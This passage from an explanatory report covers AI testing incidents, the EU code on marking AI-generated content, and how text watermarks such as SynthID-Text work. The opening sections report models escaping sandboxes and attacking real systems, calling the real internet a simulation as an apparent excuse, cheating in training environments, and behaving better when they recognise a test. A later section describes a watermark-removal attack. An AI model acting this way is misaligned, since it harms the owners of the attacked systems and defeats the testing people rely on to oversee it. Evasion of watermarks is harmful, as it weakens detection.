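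METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. It wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. METR's agreement to investigate the Anthropic incidents covers an initial eight weeks and can be extended, which is much more realistic than the six days at OpenAI.

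### When a model recognises a test

A sealed environment is safer but less like the real world, and a model that notices this may behave differently. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that extra training had cut the o3 model's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But they also found that the model broke rules less often when it was aware of being tested, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from it recognising the tests.

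This can make a passing result much less reassuring. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. If it breaks the rules in 0.4 per cent of all tests, it breaks them in 4 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise, and the higher rate may better predict its behaviour in ordinary use.

Anthropic's incidents involved a different mistake, in which the models described the real internet as a simulation. In July, the company largely accepted these statements and called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It withdrew that judgement in a later assessment. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation seems to have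 been at least partly an excuse.

Good behaviour in one run can also be misleading. An internal Anthropic model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, and in July the company presented this as an encouraging sign. When researchers reran the episode, the model continued the attack in most cases.

Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The 30 per cent rate could therefore mean very little, or it could mean that these models make excuses as Mythos 5 did.

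Testers could report separate results for runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test. That would be an improvement, but models don't write down everything that influences them, so in some of the remaining runs the model would still have recognised the test. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope.

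### Whether to make these tests compulsory

Britain was already considering a law when the incidents became public. On 8 July, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, eWeek reports. He added that AISI already receives early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. For those companies, a statute would mainly remove the option to withdraw. It would also have to specify whether AISI tests a model alone or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. Testing an agent is more informative, but the tests that went wrong in July were of this kind.

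A rule requiring testing before release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The agents' unauthorised messages began in May, during training. Both facts support requiring a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to begin.

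OpenAI did something similar voluntarily in August. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. A full safety case would also have to cover the training tasks. During a freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for faults, including broken tasks and tasks that allowed cheating. It later trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems.

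A safety case is only as reliable as its evidence. If Anthropic had based one for Mythos 5 on its pre-release audits, it would probably have concluded that behaviour like this was unlikely.

Compulsory testing could also increase the danger, since each new test of hacking ability gives a capable model another chance to reach real systems. In Anthropic's first review, about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. At that rate, another 100,000 runs would lead to about four more break-ins. But the rate depends mostly on an unnoticed open connection, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. Isolation at each testing site therefore matters more than the number of runs.

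This favours a small number of well-inspected facilities whose results several regulators accept, rather than a separate test for each law. But relying on a few testers has its own risk. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google all reached real companies during tests that involved the same contractor, Irregular. Inspectors would have to try to break each facility's isolation themselves, and repeat this whenever its network or the models under test changed.

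## The European marking code as an engineering specification

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) supplies the engineering detail that Article 50 of the AI Act leaves out. The Commission published this marking code on 10 June 2026. Section 1 is for providers, and Section 2 covers the visible labels that deployers must use.

Section 1 uses set words to show how binding each measure is, much as internet standards use "must", "should" and "may". "Will" means that a signatory has to carry out the measure and authorities will monitor it. "Encouraged" means that the measure is recommended but voluntary, and "may" gives the signatory an option or a choice of method.

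| Subject | Mandatory for signatories | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Signed metadata and a watermark, or a watermark alone for plain text | Fingerprinting, logging, and naming the system and company in the metadata |
| Existing marks | Best efforts to keep metadata on inputs; terms of use that forbid removing it | Preserving metadata on the signatory's own platform or search engine |
| Detection | A detector for every kind of mark used, with signed results on request | Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content |
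| Testing | Tests before release and regularly afterwards | Outside experts and red-teaming |
| Interoperability | Standard metadata now, and a solution for watermarks by 2 February 2027 | Joining a task force or standards body |
| Visible labels | None in Section 1 | A function that lets users add a label |
| Records | A documented compliance process, staff training and cooperation with authorities | Teaching materials for the public |

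### Two layers for files, one for plain text

Images, audio, video and "containerised" text, such as the text in a PDF or Word document, need both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Both are needed because metadata holds an exact record but is easily lost when someone copies the content out of its file, while a watermark stays in the content but can carry less information.

The compulsory metadata contains only a record of whether AI generated or manipulated the content, a digital signature and, if the time is available to the system, a timestamp. Naming the product, company and model version is voluntary, although the signature's certificate will probably identify the company.

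Plain text needs only a watermark, because characters copied from a chat can't carry metadata. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, needs no watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues chose that threshold because existing techniques achieve "at least a basic level of reliability" at 200 tokens, and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. They do not specify how to count tokens, and each model family splits text differently. The same message often takes more tokens in Greek or Hungarian than in English, so the watermarking requirement may begin at fewer words in those languages.

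The boundary between plain and containerised text is also unclear on the web. The code's glossary lists HTML files as containers but treats text shown on a website or in a chat as plain text. A chatbot's answer therefore needs one layer, while a finished web page exported from a tool presumably needs two.

A single layer is also enough for a physical product that keeps its output inside a closed environment and mainly gives instructions, such as a car's navigation system. A provider may replace the two layers with any technique it can prove works at least as well. Until recognised benchmarks exist, it can use its own documented tests as proof, subject to review by the authorities.

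Providers may add fingerprinting or logging but can't rely on either alone. A fingerprint is a compact description of an image or recording that a provider can use to look it up later, even if the image or recording has changed somewhat. Logging stores the output word for word, so it could identify copied text much shorter than 200 tokens, but the provider would have to keep its users' conversations. A provider that logs must limit the log to outputs, let users control what it keeps, and delete the content once it has served its purpose.

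### Marks already on the input

People often give an AI system a picture or document that another system has already marked. Signatories must make best efforts to keep any existing metadata they can recognise under open standards. They must forbid users from removing or tampering with metadata, and they may not sell or advertise tools whose purpose is to get around the marks.

The duty to preserve marks on inputs does not cover another company's watermark, which the provider may be unable to detect. An image editor that regenerates a whole picture could therefore destroy the original watermark and add its own. Anyone checking the result would still learn that AI was involved, but might not be able to identify the system that made the first version.

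### Detectors and who may use them

A mark is of no use to the public without a detector. Signatories can publish a specification that lets others build one, offer software to download, or run a cloud service. The code only requires a cloud service to be accessible to users in the EU and to comply with EU data protection law. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, misstates this as a requirement that the tools be hosted in the EU or run locally.

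Detection is free, except that providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very many requests if the detector is expensive to run. These providers may never charge or limit regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions or civil society groups.

Someone who submits an unpublished manuscript or a private photograph to a detector has to trust the company that receives it. Signatories must therefore delete submitted content as soon as the check is finished, and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. The code also encourages them to design detectors that work without receiving readable content.

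On request, the user can download a digitally signed result containing a hash of the submitted content, an identifier for the detector and a timestamp. The hash lets a court or an editor confirm later that the result belongs to a particular file. The user has to keep that exact file, because changing a single comma produces a different hash and the provider no longer has a copy.

Signatories may restrict plain-text detectors to verified experts, because these detectors are less reliable and could mislead the public. The restriction must end once more reliable detectors become the state of the art. Until then, it could put students at a disadvantage. Infostart expects marking to make it much riskier for students to hand in a chatbot's work. Educational organisations count as experts and can get access to the detectors, but a student accused of cheating apparently cannot. The student could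 ask the university for the signed result, but couldn't test whether the detector also flags essays they definitely wrote themselves.

Detectors must also outlast the products whose output they check. A replacement must work at least as well as the old detector and still read the old marks. A company that shuts down its own detector without replacing it must hand it to the authorities.

### Four requirements and few numbers

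Signatories' layers must together meet the Act's four requirements, so a weakness in one layer can be acceptable if another makes up for it.

- Effectiveness (Measure 3.1) means that people can access the detection results and understand them. It has no numerical measure, though a provider may test the results on a panel of users.
- Reliability (Measure 3.2) is the detector's accuracy on unaltered content. Providers must measure error rates on their own marked output and on other content, and show how accuracy varies with length, size, diversity and meaning.
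- Robustness (Measure 3.3) is accuracy after the content has changed. The changes include ordinary processing, such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing or printing and scanning, as well as deliberate attempts to remove a mark or copy it onto something else.
- Interoperability (Measure 3.4) means that people can detect AI-generated content across different systems, whichever technique each provider uses.

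An engineer looking for pass marks will find fixed values for the procedures and almost none for performance.

| Item | Value in the code |
|---|---|
| Layers | Two, with the exceptions above |
| Shortest text that needs a watermark | 200 tokens |
| User limit for charging a fee | Fewer than 1,000,000 a month |
| Retention of submitted content | Only for the duration of the check |
| Deadline for interoperable watermark detection | 2 February 2027 |
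| Highest acceptable false positive rate | None; error rates must be "low" |
| Highest acceptable share of missed marks | None |
| Amount of cropping, compression or rewording a mark must survive | None |
| Number of test samples | None |
| Time between tests | "Regularly" |

Two providers could both call their error rates low even if one detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written texts and the other 0.01 per cent. In a million such texts, the first would wrongly flag 10,000 and the second 100. Sample size also matters because, by the rule of three, a provider would have to test about 30,000 human-written texts without a false alarm to support a claim of 0.01 per cent.

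Measure 4.2 leaves these choices largely to the provider. The provider must test under realistic conditions, using internal benchmarks and good industry practice until recognised methods emerge, particularly ones the AI Office endorses. A company that builds on another firm's model may rely on that firm's test results but remains responsible for compliance. Authorities can request the compliance documentation, but providers don't have to publish their test results.

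A single limit for all types of content would make little sense, since a 200-token answer gives a detector much less data to analyze than a ten-minute video. Outsiders can also fill part of the gap. For example, a university can generate 10,000 images with a public service, process them in ordinary ways, and count how many marks the free detector still finds.

### Finding the right detector

Each company's watermark generally needs its own detector. Someone with a picture of unknown origin might have to try one detector after another, and each would add to the chance of a false alarm. If 50 independent detectors each had a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, about 5 per cent of unmarked pictures would trigger at least one of them.

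Signed metadata already has a usable standard, so signatories must adopt it from the start. For watermarks, they have until 2 February 2027 to implement at least one of four solutions.

| Route | How it works | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard access method | A common interface sends the query to the relevant detectors and returns results that any checking tool can interpret | Without a clue to the origin, the tool may have to query many companies |
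| Public signpost | An openly readable mark in the content indicates which detector to use | A mark that everyone can read may be easier to remove or imitate |
| Shared detector | A consortium runs one detector for all its members and lets other signatories join | Members must protect technical secrets while working together |
| Another solution | Any method that makes detection comparably interoperable | Someone has to decide what is comparable |

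Signatories don't have to agree on one route, so one company could choose signposts, another a consortium and a third the common interface. The shared detector has to work with other detection solutions, and tools using the common interface may also read signposts, but the public still isn't guaranteed a single checking tool. A newsroom, for example, may still need several after the deadline.

Until February, signatories need only explain publicly how to access and integrate their detectors. The European Commission planned to launch two task forces of signatories in September to share good practice and improve the technology. Signatories must also cooperate on later standards as far as their resources allow, and adopt them in a timely manner.

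### Output that needs no mark

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved on 20 July, set out many exemptions from marking. Infostart's report that providers must now mark all the text, images, audio and video they generate is therefore too broad. Like the compute guidelines, these guidelines are not binding.

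The exemption for source code also covers comments that form an integral part of the code. The Commission reasons that Article 50 is meant to protect people from deception, while code is written for computers to execute. A programming assistant can therefore leave the code it generates unmarked, but a long explanation in the chat needs a watermark.

The Act itself exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the input. The guidelines give examples on both sides of the line:

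| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and lightly polishing style | Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Minor cropping and colour correction | Adding or removing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
| Blurring a face | Replacing a face |
| Transcribing a conversation | Generating realistic speech in a particular person's voice |
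| Intermediate material in film or game production | The finished AI-generated film |

Many writing tools both correct and rewrite text. The provider of such a tool has to decide which outputs change the text enough to need a mark, and the European Commission wants a case-by-case assessment of meaning, style and intent. A tool that marked every output would be simpler to build, but a detector would then flag an essay that a student wrote alone and ran through a grammar checker. The exemption helps to prevent such mistakes.

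The exemption for translation fits awkwardly with the marking code, which lists repeated translation among the changes that marking should survive where feasible. If a company publishes an AI-written report in several languages, perhaps only the original will have a detectable mark.

Companies can also leave internal material unmarked if it is strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals at the provider and the deployer may see it, and the company has safeguards to keep it internal. In games and virtual reality, providers may leave content unmarked if people see it only once, nobody records it, marking is not technically feasible, and users know that AI generates it.

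### Models whose weights are public

The AI Act exempts much open-source AI, but not from Article 50, so anyone who releases a complete generative system under an open licence must mark its output. The European Commission treats a model that is not a complete system as a component, and the marking duty does not apply to components. A laboratory that publishes only weights is therefore encouraged, but not required, to build marking into the model. A company that turns those weights into an app becomes a provider and must ensure that the app marks its output.

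This division is hard to enforce once people can run the weights on their own computers. A text watermark usually works in the software that picks the next token, and whoever runs the model controls that software. The deployer duties don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. If someone downloads unmarked weights and generates text at home, apparently nobody has broken the marking rules.

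Bontcheva and colleagues make two further allowances that matter for public weights. An open-source provider need only say in its documentation that users should leave metadata in place, because a binding ban on removing it could conflict with the licence. The code also relaxes the rule on keeping signing keys secret where a local installation makes that impossible. The second allowance is realistic, but anyone who extracts such a key could sign content in the provider's name, so the signature would be weaker evidence of origin.

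Developers of the largest open models may face a stricter duty under Article 55. The European Commission notes that marking built into the model can be one of a developer's measures to reduce systemic risk.

### How the drafts changed

The drafters published a first version on 17 December 2025 and a second on 5 March 2026, each followed by a consultation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*. More than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part in the process, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

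Freshfields compared the versions and found that the final code is softer in some places and stricter in others.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Several layers, with no details (first draft) | Two layers in most cases, one for plain text and closed products |
| Fingerprinting and logging | Required "where necessary" (first draft) | Optional |
| Openly readable watermark for audio, images and video | Mandatory (second draft) | One of several routes to interoperability |
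| Detection fees | No exception for smaller providers | Limited fees for providers with fewer than a million users |
| Interoperable watermark detection | Weaker obligation | Mandatory by 2 February 2027 |

The final text mentions problems of privacy, security, scale and cost with fingerprinting and logging. These help explain why both became optional.

The second draft required an openly readable watermark, so checking tools could have relied on finding the same kind of mark in every signatory's images, audio and video. The final version makes that watermark optional, which lets companies use a better method if they have one, at the risk that they choose different ones.

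Reed Smith, another law firm, reports that the final guidelines greatly expanded the list of content that need not be marked, explicitly adding source code, translations, short outputs and messages between machines. They also distinguished more clearly between open-source systems and components.

The code will need to change as marking and detection improve. The AI Office plans to review it at least every two years, which is slow compared with the development of new models, but it may also update the code in response to new techniques.

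### Adequacy, signatories and supervision

The Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board agreed the next day. If they had rejected it, the Commission could have imposed common rules on every provider through an implementing act. Authorities will mainly check whether a signatory follows the code, and they may count its efforts in its favour when setting a fine, but signing does not give it a safe harbour.

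As with the safety code, the European Commission expects a company that doesn't sign the marking code to compare its own measures with the code's, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information and access.

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed Section 1, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The total includes companies that sell marking or detection tools as well as AI developers. Meta signed even though it had refused to sign the safety code. xAI had signed the safety code but was not on the European Commission's list for marking. The image generator Midjourney and the voice company ElevenLabs were also missing. They have the same legal duty as the signatories and may be meeting it by other means.

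Who enforces the rules depends on who made the underlying model. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as an image app that a Swedish start-up builds on another company's model. Dagens PS reported that the Swedish telecoms authority's mandate has ended, which should therefore matter mainly for systems under national supervision.

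Since the grace period ended on 2 December, authorities have been able to enforce the marking requirements for older systems too. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may file. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of €15 million and 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

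Even with full compliance, a great deal of AI content would be unmarked. Providers don't have to mark anything their systems generated before 2 August, and older systems had until December to start. Short texts, translations and the output of privately run models may also have no marks, and editing can destroy a mark. Detecting a mark can be good evidence of AI involvement if the detector's false positive rate is low, but failing to find one is little reason to think a person made the content.

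## SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude: how a text watermark works and fails

The European marking code relies on a watermark alone for plain text, so any weakness in text watermarks also weakens the rule. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text is the best-documented system in use. Google has used it to mark answers from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Anthropic announced a version for Claude in August 2026.

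### Replacing the random draw

Software normally picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", the model might give "grey" 50 per cent, "overcast" 30 per cent and "windy" 20 per cent. The software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "grey" if the number is below 0.5, "overcast" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "windy" otherwise.

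A watermark replaces this random number with one calculated from a secret key and the last few tokens. The calculation uses a pseudorandom function, whose results look random to anyone without the key but are always the same for the same inputs. Someone with the key can later repeat the calculation for each token of a finished text, without running the model, and check whether the words follow the numbers more closely than they would by chance. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random, but someone who knows the digits can recognise the game afterwards.

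Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, proposed the first of these schemes in 2022 while on leave at OpenAI. The key gives each token i a number r_i between 0 and 1, and p_i is the model's probability for that token. The software picks the token with the largest value of:

r_i^(1/p_i)

Suppose the key gives "grey" 0.5, "overcast" 0.8 and "windy" 0.6. Their values are 0.5^2 = 0.25, 0.8^3.33 = 0.48 and 0.6^5 = 0.08, so the software writes "overcast". An unlikely token needs a very high number to win, and the exponent makes each token win with exactly the probability the model gave it. This works because −ln(r_i)/p_i, which is smallest for the winning token, behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p_i. When the rates of several such events add up to 1, event i comes first with probability p_i.

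*MirrorMark* (2026) explains that the r values of the chosen tokens are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text but lean towards 1 in marked text. The detector typically adds up −ln(1 − r) over all the tokens. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) uses this score as a baseline for newer ones. In unmarked text, each token adds 1 to the score on average. In marked text, the average is 1.5 for tokens to which the model gave a 50 per cent chance and 2.9 for those with a 10 per cent chance.

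### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, takes a different approach that deliberately changes the probabilities. At each step, a random number generator divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then adds a constant δ to the raw score (logit) of every green token. If the green tokens together had probability G, the new probability of a green token is:

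p_i × e^δ / (G × e^δ + 1 − G)

The formula for red tokens is the same, but without e^δ in the numerator. If δ = 2 and "overcast" is the only green word of the three, its probability rises from 30 to 76 per cent. The detector divides the vocabulary in the same way and counts the green tokens. Human writers don't know the lists, so about half their tokens should be green if half the vocabulary is.

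This scheme does not preserve the model's probabilities, even on average. Across all eight ways of colouring the three words, the probability of "grey" would average 46 per cent instead of 50, and that of "windy" 23 per cent instead of 20. The green-list method therefore makes unlikely words somewhat more common. A larger δ makes the mark easier to detect but distorts the probabilities more.

### A tournament between words

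SynthID-Text gets a strong signal without that distortion by making candidate tokens compete. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in Nature, describe the procedure:

1. The software calculates a seed from the key and the last four tokens.
2. For each round of the tournament, the seed gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1.
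3. The software draws candidates from the model's own distribution, with repeats allowed. A tournament of m rounds needs 2^m of them.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher bit for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
5. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

A three-round tournament needs eight candidates. Suppose the draw produces "grey" four times, "overcast" three times and "windy" once. Suppose also that the bits for the three rounds are 0, 1, 1 for "grey"; 1, 0, 0 for "overcast"; and 1, 1, 0 for "windy".

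| Round | Pairs | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | grey–overcast, grey–windy, grey–grey, overcast–overcast | overcast, windy, grey, overcast |
| 2 | overcast–windy, grey–overcast | windy, grey |
| 3 | windy–grey | grey |

The software writes "grey", whose bits average 0.67. The detector recalculates the bits of every token in a text for all rounds and averages them. Unmarked text should score about 0.5 and marked text slightly more.

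The published experiments generally used 30 rounds, which would require over a billion candidates for each token. The software can avoid drawing them by calculating the winner's probabilities directly. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula for one round:

new p = p × (1 + g − r)

Here g is the token's bit, and r is the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. In the first round of the example, r is 0.5, so the probability of "grey" falls to 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.25.

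| Word | Model's probability | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 25% | 36% | 59% |
| overcast | 30% | 45% | 20% | 13% |
| windy | 20% | 30% | 44% | 28% |

### What "preserving the distribution" means

The scheme leaves each token's probability unchanged on average over all possible seeds, even though the example seed raised "grey" from 50 to 59 per cent. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so g and r both average one half, and p × (1 + ½ − ½) equals p. Later rounds use fresh bits, so the same reasoning applies to them. Dathathri and colleagues call this property single-token non-distortion, and Aaronson's scheme has it too. The tournament loses it if more than two candidates compete in each match, a setting that strengthens the watermark but somewhat reduces text quality.

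Even with single-token non-distortion, the same four tokens produce the same seed whenever they recur, so the software tilts the next choice the same way each time. This can push a model into repetitive loops. SynthID-Text therefore uses repeated context masking: it keeps track of the four-token contexts already used in an answer and picks the next token without the watermark when one recurs. The average probability of a whole answer is then the same as without the watermark.

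The guarantee covers one answer at a time in the configuration that Google tested and deployed. If 1,000 users asked a question that led to the same words about the weather, about 594 of them, instead of 500, would read "grey", because the key and context would be the same. Answers to the same question therefore become more alike. Google could extend the memory over many answers, but that would take more computation and make the mark harder to detect. Aaronson's scheme produces less variety, since a given seed and set of probabilities always produce the same token. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text preserved more variety for the same detection rate.

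### False alarms in a million texts

Detection is easiest to work through for a green-list watermark with half the vocabulary green. A human text of T tokens should have about T/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √T/2. The detector calculates how many standard deviations the actual count is above the expected one:

z = (green tokens − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z = (130 − 100)/√50 = 4.24. The chance that a human text scores at least that high is about 1 in 90,000. With the same 65 per cent green share but only 50 tokens, z is 2.12 and the chance is about 1 in 60.

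| Tokens | z at 65% green | Chance for a human text | False alarms in a million human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.12 | 1 in 60 | 17,000 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 1 in 740 | 1,350 |
| 200 | 4.24 | 1 in 90,000 | 11 |
| 400 | 6.00 | 1 in a billion | Almost certainly none |

A university that used the 50-token cut-off on a million human texts would wrongly flag about 17,000. If it also received 10,000 marked texts and caught them all, 63 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a cut-off of z = 4, which wrongly flags about 30 human texts per million. A text with 65 per cent green tokens needs about 178 tokens to reach that score, so the European code's 200-token minimum seems reasonable.

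These probabilities come from the bell curve, which approximates the real distribution. An exact calculation for 130 green tokens out of 200 gives about 1 in 75,000. Repetition causes larger errors. If a contract repeats the same clause ten times, the detector may count one chance run of green tokens ten times, although it is only one piece of evidence. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work that found substantial differences between the theoretical and actual false positive rates of these tests. A provider should therefore measure the rate on real human texts, including repetitive ones, as well as calculating it.

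### Where the signal is weak

A watermark can influence a word choice only if the model has more than one plausible option. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so every candidate in the tournament would be that word, and it would win whatever its bits were.

The size of the effect depends on C, the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same token. In the first round, the winner's bit is 1 with probability (3 − C)/4. For the three weather words, C = 0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38, so the winner has a 1 about 65.5 per cent of the time. If the model is 99 per cent sure of one word and gives another the remaining 1 per cent, the figure is 50.5 per cent, barely above chance. Green lists also have little effect when the model is this confident. With δ = 2, a green word with a 1 per cent chance rises to only 7 per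 cent if the other 99 per cent belongs to a red word.

Code often allows only one correct next token, so it carries less of the watermark than prose, though comments leave more choice. Short factual answers also leave little choice. Larger models tend to be more certain of their next token, according to Dathathri and colleagues, and training on human feedback can further reduce the variety of their output. Text watermarks could therefore become harder to detect as models improve, unless watermarking methods improve too.

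Light editing causes a different problem because most of the words come from a person. If Claude corrects ten words in a 500-word letter, only those ten can carry the mark. Mixing AI text into human text also dilutes the mark. If someone puts the 200-token passage with 130 green tokens into an essay with 800 human tokens, the essay will have about 530 green tokens out of 1,000. Its z score will be 1.90, and about one human text in 35 would score at least that high. The detector could check each paragraph separately, but every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

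### The Gemini experiment

Before adopting SynthID-Text, Google tested whether users noticed it. It sent a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Over about 20 million responses, the watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01 per cent higher and its thumbs-down rate was 0.02 per cent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

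The 20 million figure counts responses, most of which users presumably didn't rate. If they rated 1 per cent, each model would have received about 100,000 ratings, enough to detect a difference of roughly half a percentage point. The experiment therefore rules out a noticeable drop in satisfaction, but it is weaker evidence about subtler effects, such as many users getting similar phrasing.

Google also asked human raters to compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions from a public collection that calls for plain-language explanations. Gemma 7B, a small open model, wrote both sets of answers. The raters had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

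The watermark slows text generation very little. On Gemma 7B, it increased the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57 per cent, and the percentage would be smaller for a larger model. To generate text faster, production systems often have a small model propose several tokens and a large one check them. Google developed one way of combining this technique with the watermark that keeps the full speed but may weaken detection, and another that keeps detection strong but may be slower.

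Omidi and colleagues read the Nature results as showing that SynthID-Text detected 85 per cent of watermarked texts of 400 tokens, compared with 73 per cent for Aaronson's type of scheme, when 1 per cent of human texts were wrongly flagged. At 50 tokens, SynthID-Text detected only about 30 per cent. A university would want a false positive rate well below 1 per cent, so it would have to accept missing more watermarked essays. Google's other option is a detector that gives no verdict in doubtful cases.

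### Two ways to score a text

The simple mean of the bits becomes a poor score when the tournament has too many rounds, a weakness that Omidi and colleagues analysed in March 2026. Each round reduces the uncertainty in the model's choice of word. Once one word is almost certain to win, further rounds add only noise to the score. On Gemma 7B, with texts of 100 tokens and a 1 per cent false positive rate, the detection rate rose from 4 per cent with one round to 88 per cent with 28, then fell to 1 per cent with 100.

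The researchers proved that detection using the mean must rise and then fall as rounds are added, and that bits equally likely to be 0 or 1 work better than bits with any other odds. But the measured fall looks too steep for their explanation. If the signal stopped growing after 28 rounds, the added noise would still leave a detection rate of about 32 per cent at 100 rounds.

They also tested a removal attack on 1,000 texts that the mean-score detector had correctly identified. After the attack, the detector identified between 0 and 5 per cent of them, depending on the model. The texts' average score fell from 0.548 to 0.486, below the 0.5 expected of unmarked text. The theory doesn't explain that either, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

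SynthID-Text also has a Bayesian score, which most of Google's experiments used. Its detector is trained on marked and unmarked examples to learn how much evidence each round provides, and estimates the probability that a text carries the mark. Omidi and colleagues found that detection with this score levels off, rather than falling, as rounds increase. They did not report results for the removal attack against this score, so their work doesn't show that the detector Google or Anthropic uses is equally vulnerable.

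*TextSeal* (2026), which proposes a rival watermark, argues against using the Bayesian score in legal settings, where a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation. The detector's result depends on its training examples, which may not resemble the disputed text, and on the assumed share of marked texts. Suppose the pattern in an essay is 100 times as likely in marked text as in unmarked text. The probability that the essay is marked is then 99 per cent if half of all essays are marked, but about 50 per cent if only one in 100 is.

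The Bayesian score seems better for a company searching large amounts of text for its own output. A conventional test with a stated false positive rate is easier to explain and challenge in a disciplinary hearing. TextSeal applies such a test to SynthID-Text, using a z score much like the one for green lists.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text, and that it would add the mark to older models over the following months. The company applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. The mark carries no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation.

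Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 14 models with text watermarks both in Anthropic's own products and through cloud partners. They include all versions of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, and Haiku 5.5. For three of the 14, the rollout on Amazon's cloud service was due to finish by 10 November. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each had only one of the three kinds of marking on the list (text in Anthropic's products, text through cloud partners, and signed metadata in files), so each lacked a text watermark in at least one place when Anthropic compiled the list.

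Sonnet 4.6 has another gap, because its text may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes any of three common settings:

- Temperature makes the model's probabilities more even or more concentrated.
- Top_k limits the draw to a fixed number of the likeliest tokens.
- Top_p limits it to the likeliest tokens that together reach a chosen probability.

Lowering any of them leaves less randomness for a watermark to use. But the Nature paper describes SynthID-Text as compatible with all three as long as some randomness remains, and Anthropic's warning covers only Sonnet 4.6. The fault is therefore probably in how Anthropic built the watermark into that model rather than in the method.

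The detector is in private preview. Anthropic offers it to expert organisations entitled to access under the European code, and to businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic plans to expand access later.

A positive result means only that Claude was probably involved at some point. The detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, and it can't recognise text from another company's model. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that a press officer who uses Claude to tidy up or translate a human draft could give it an AI signature. The warning is fair for translation, because Claude chooses every word of the result, and Anthropic marks translations even though the Commission's guidelines exempt them. Proofreading is less of a concern because it may change too few words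 for the watermark to be detectable.

### The dispute over writing quality

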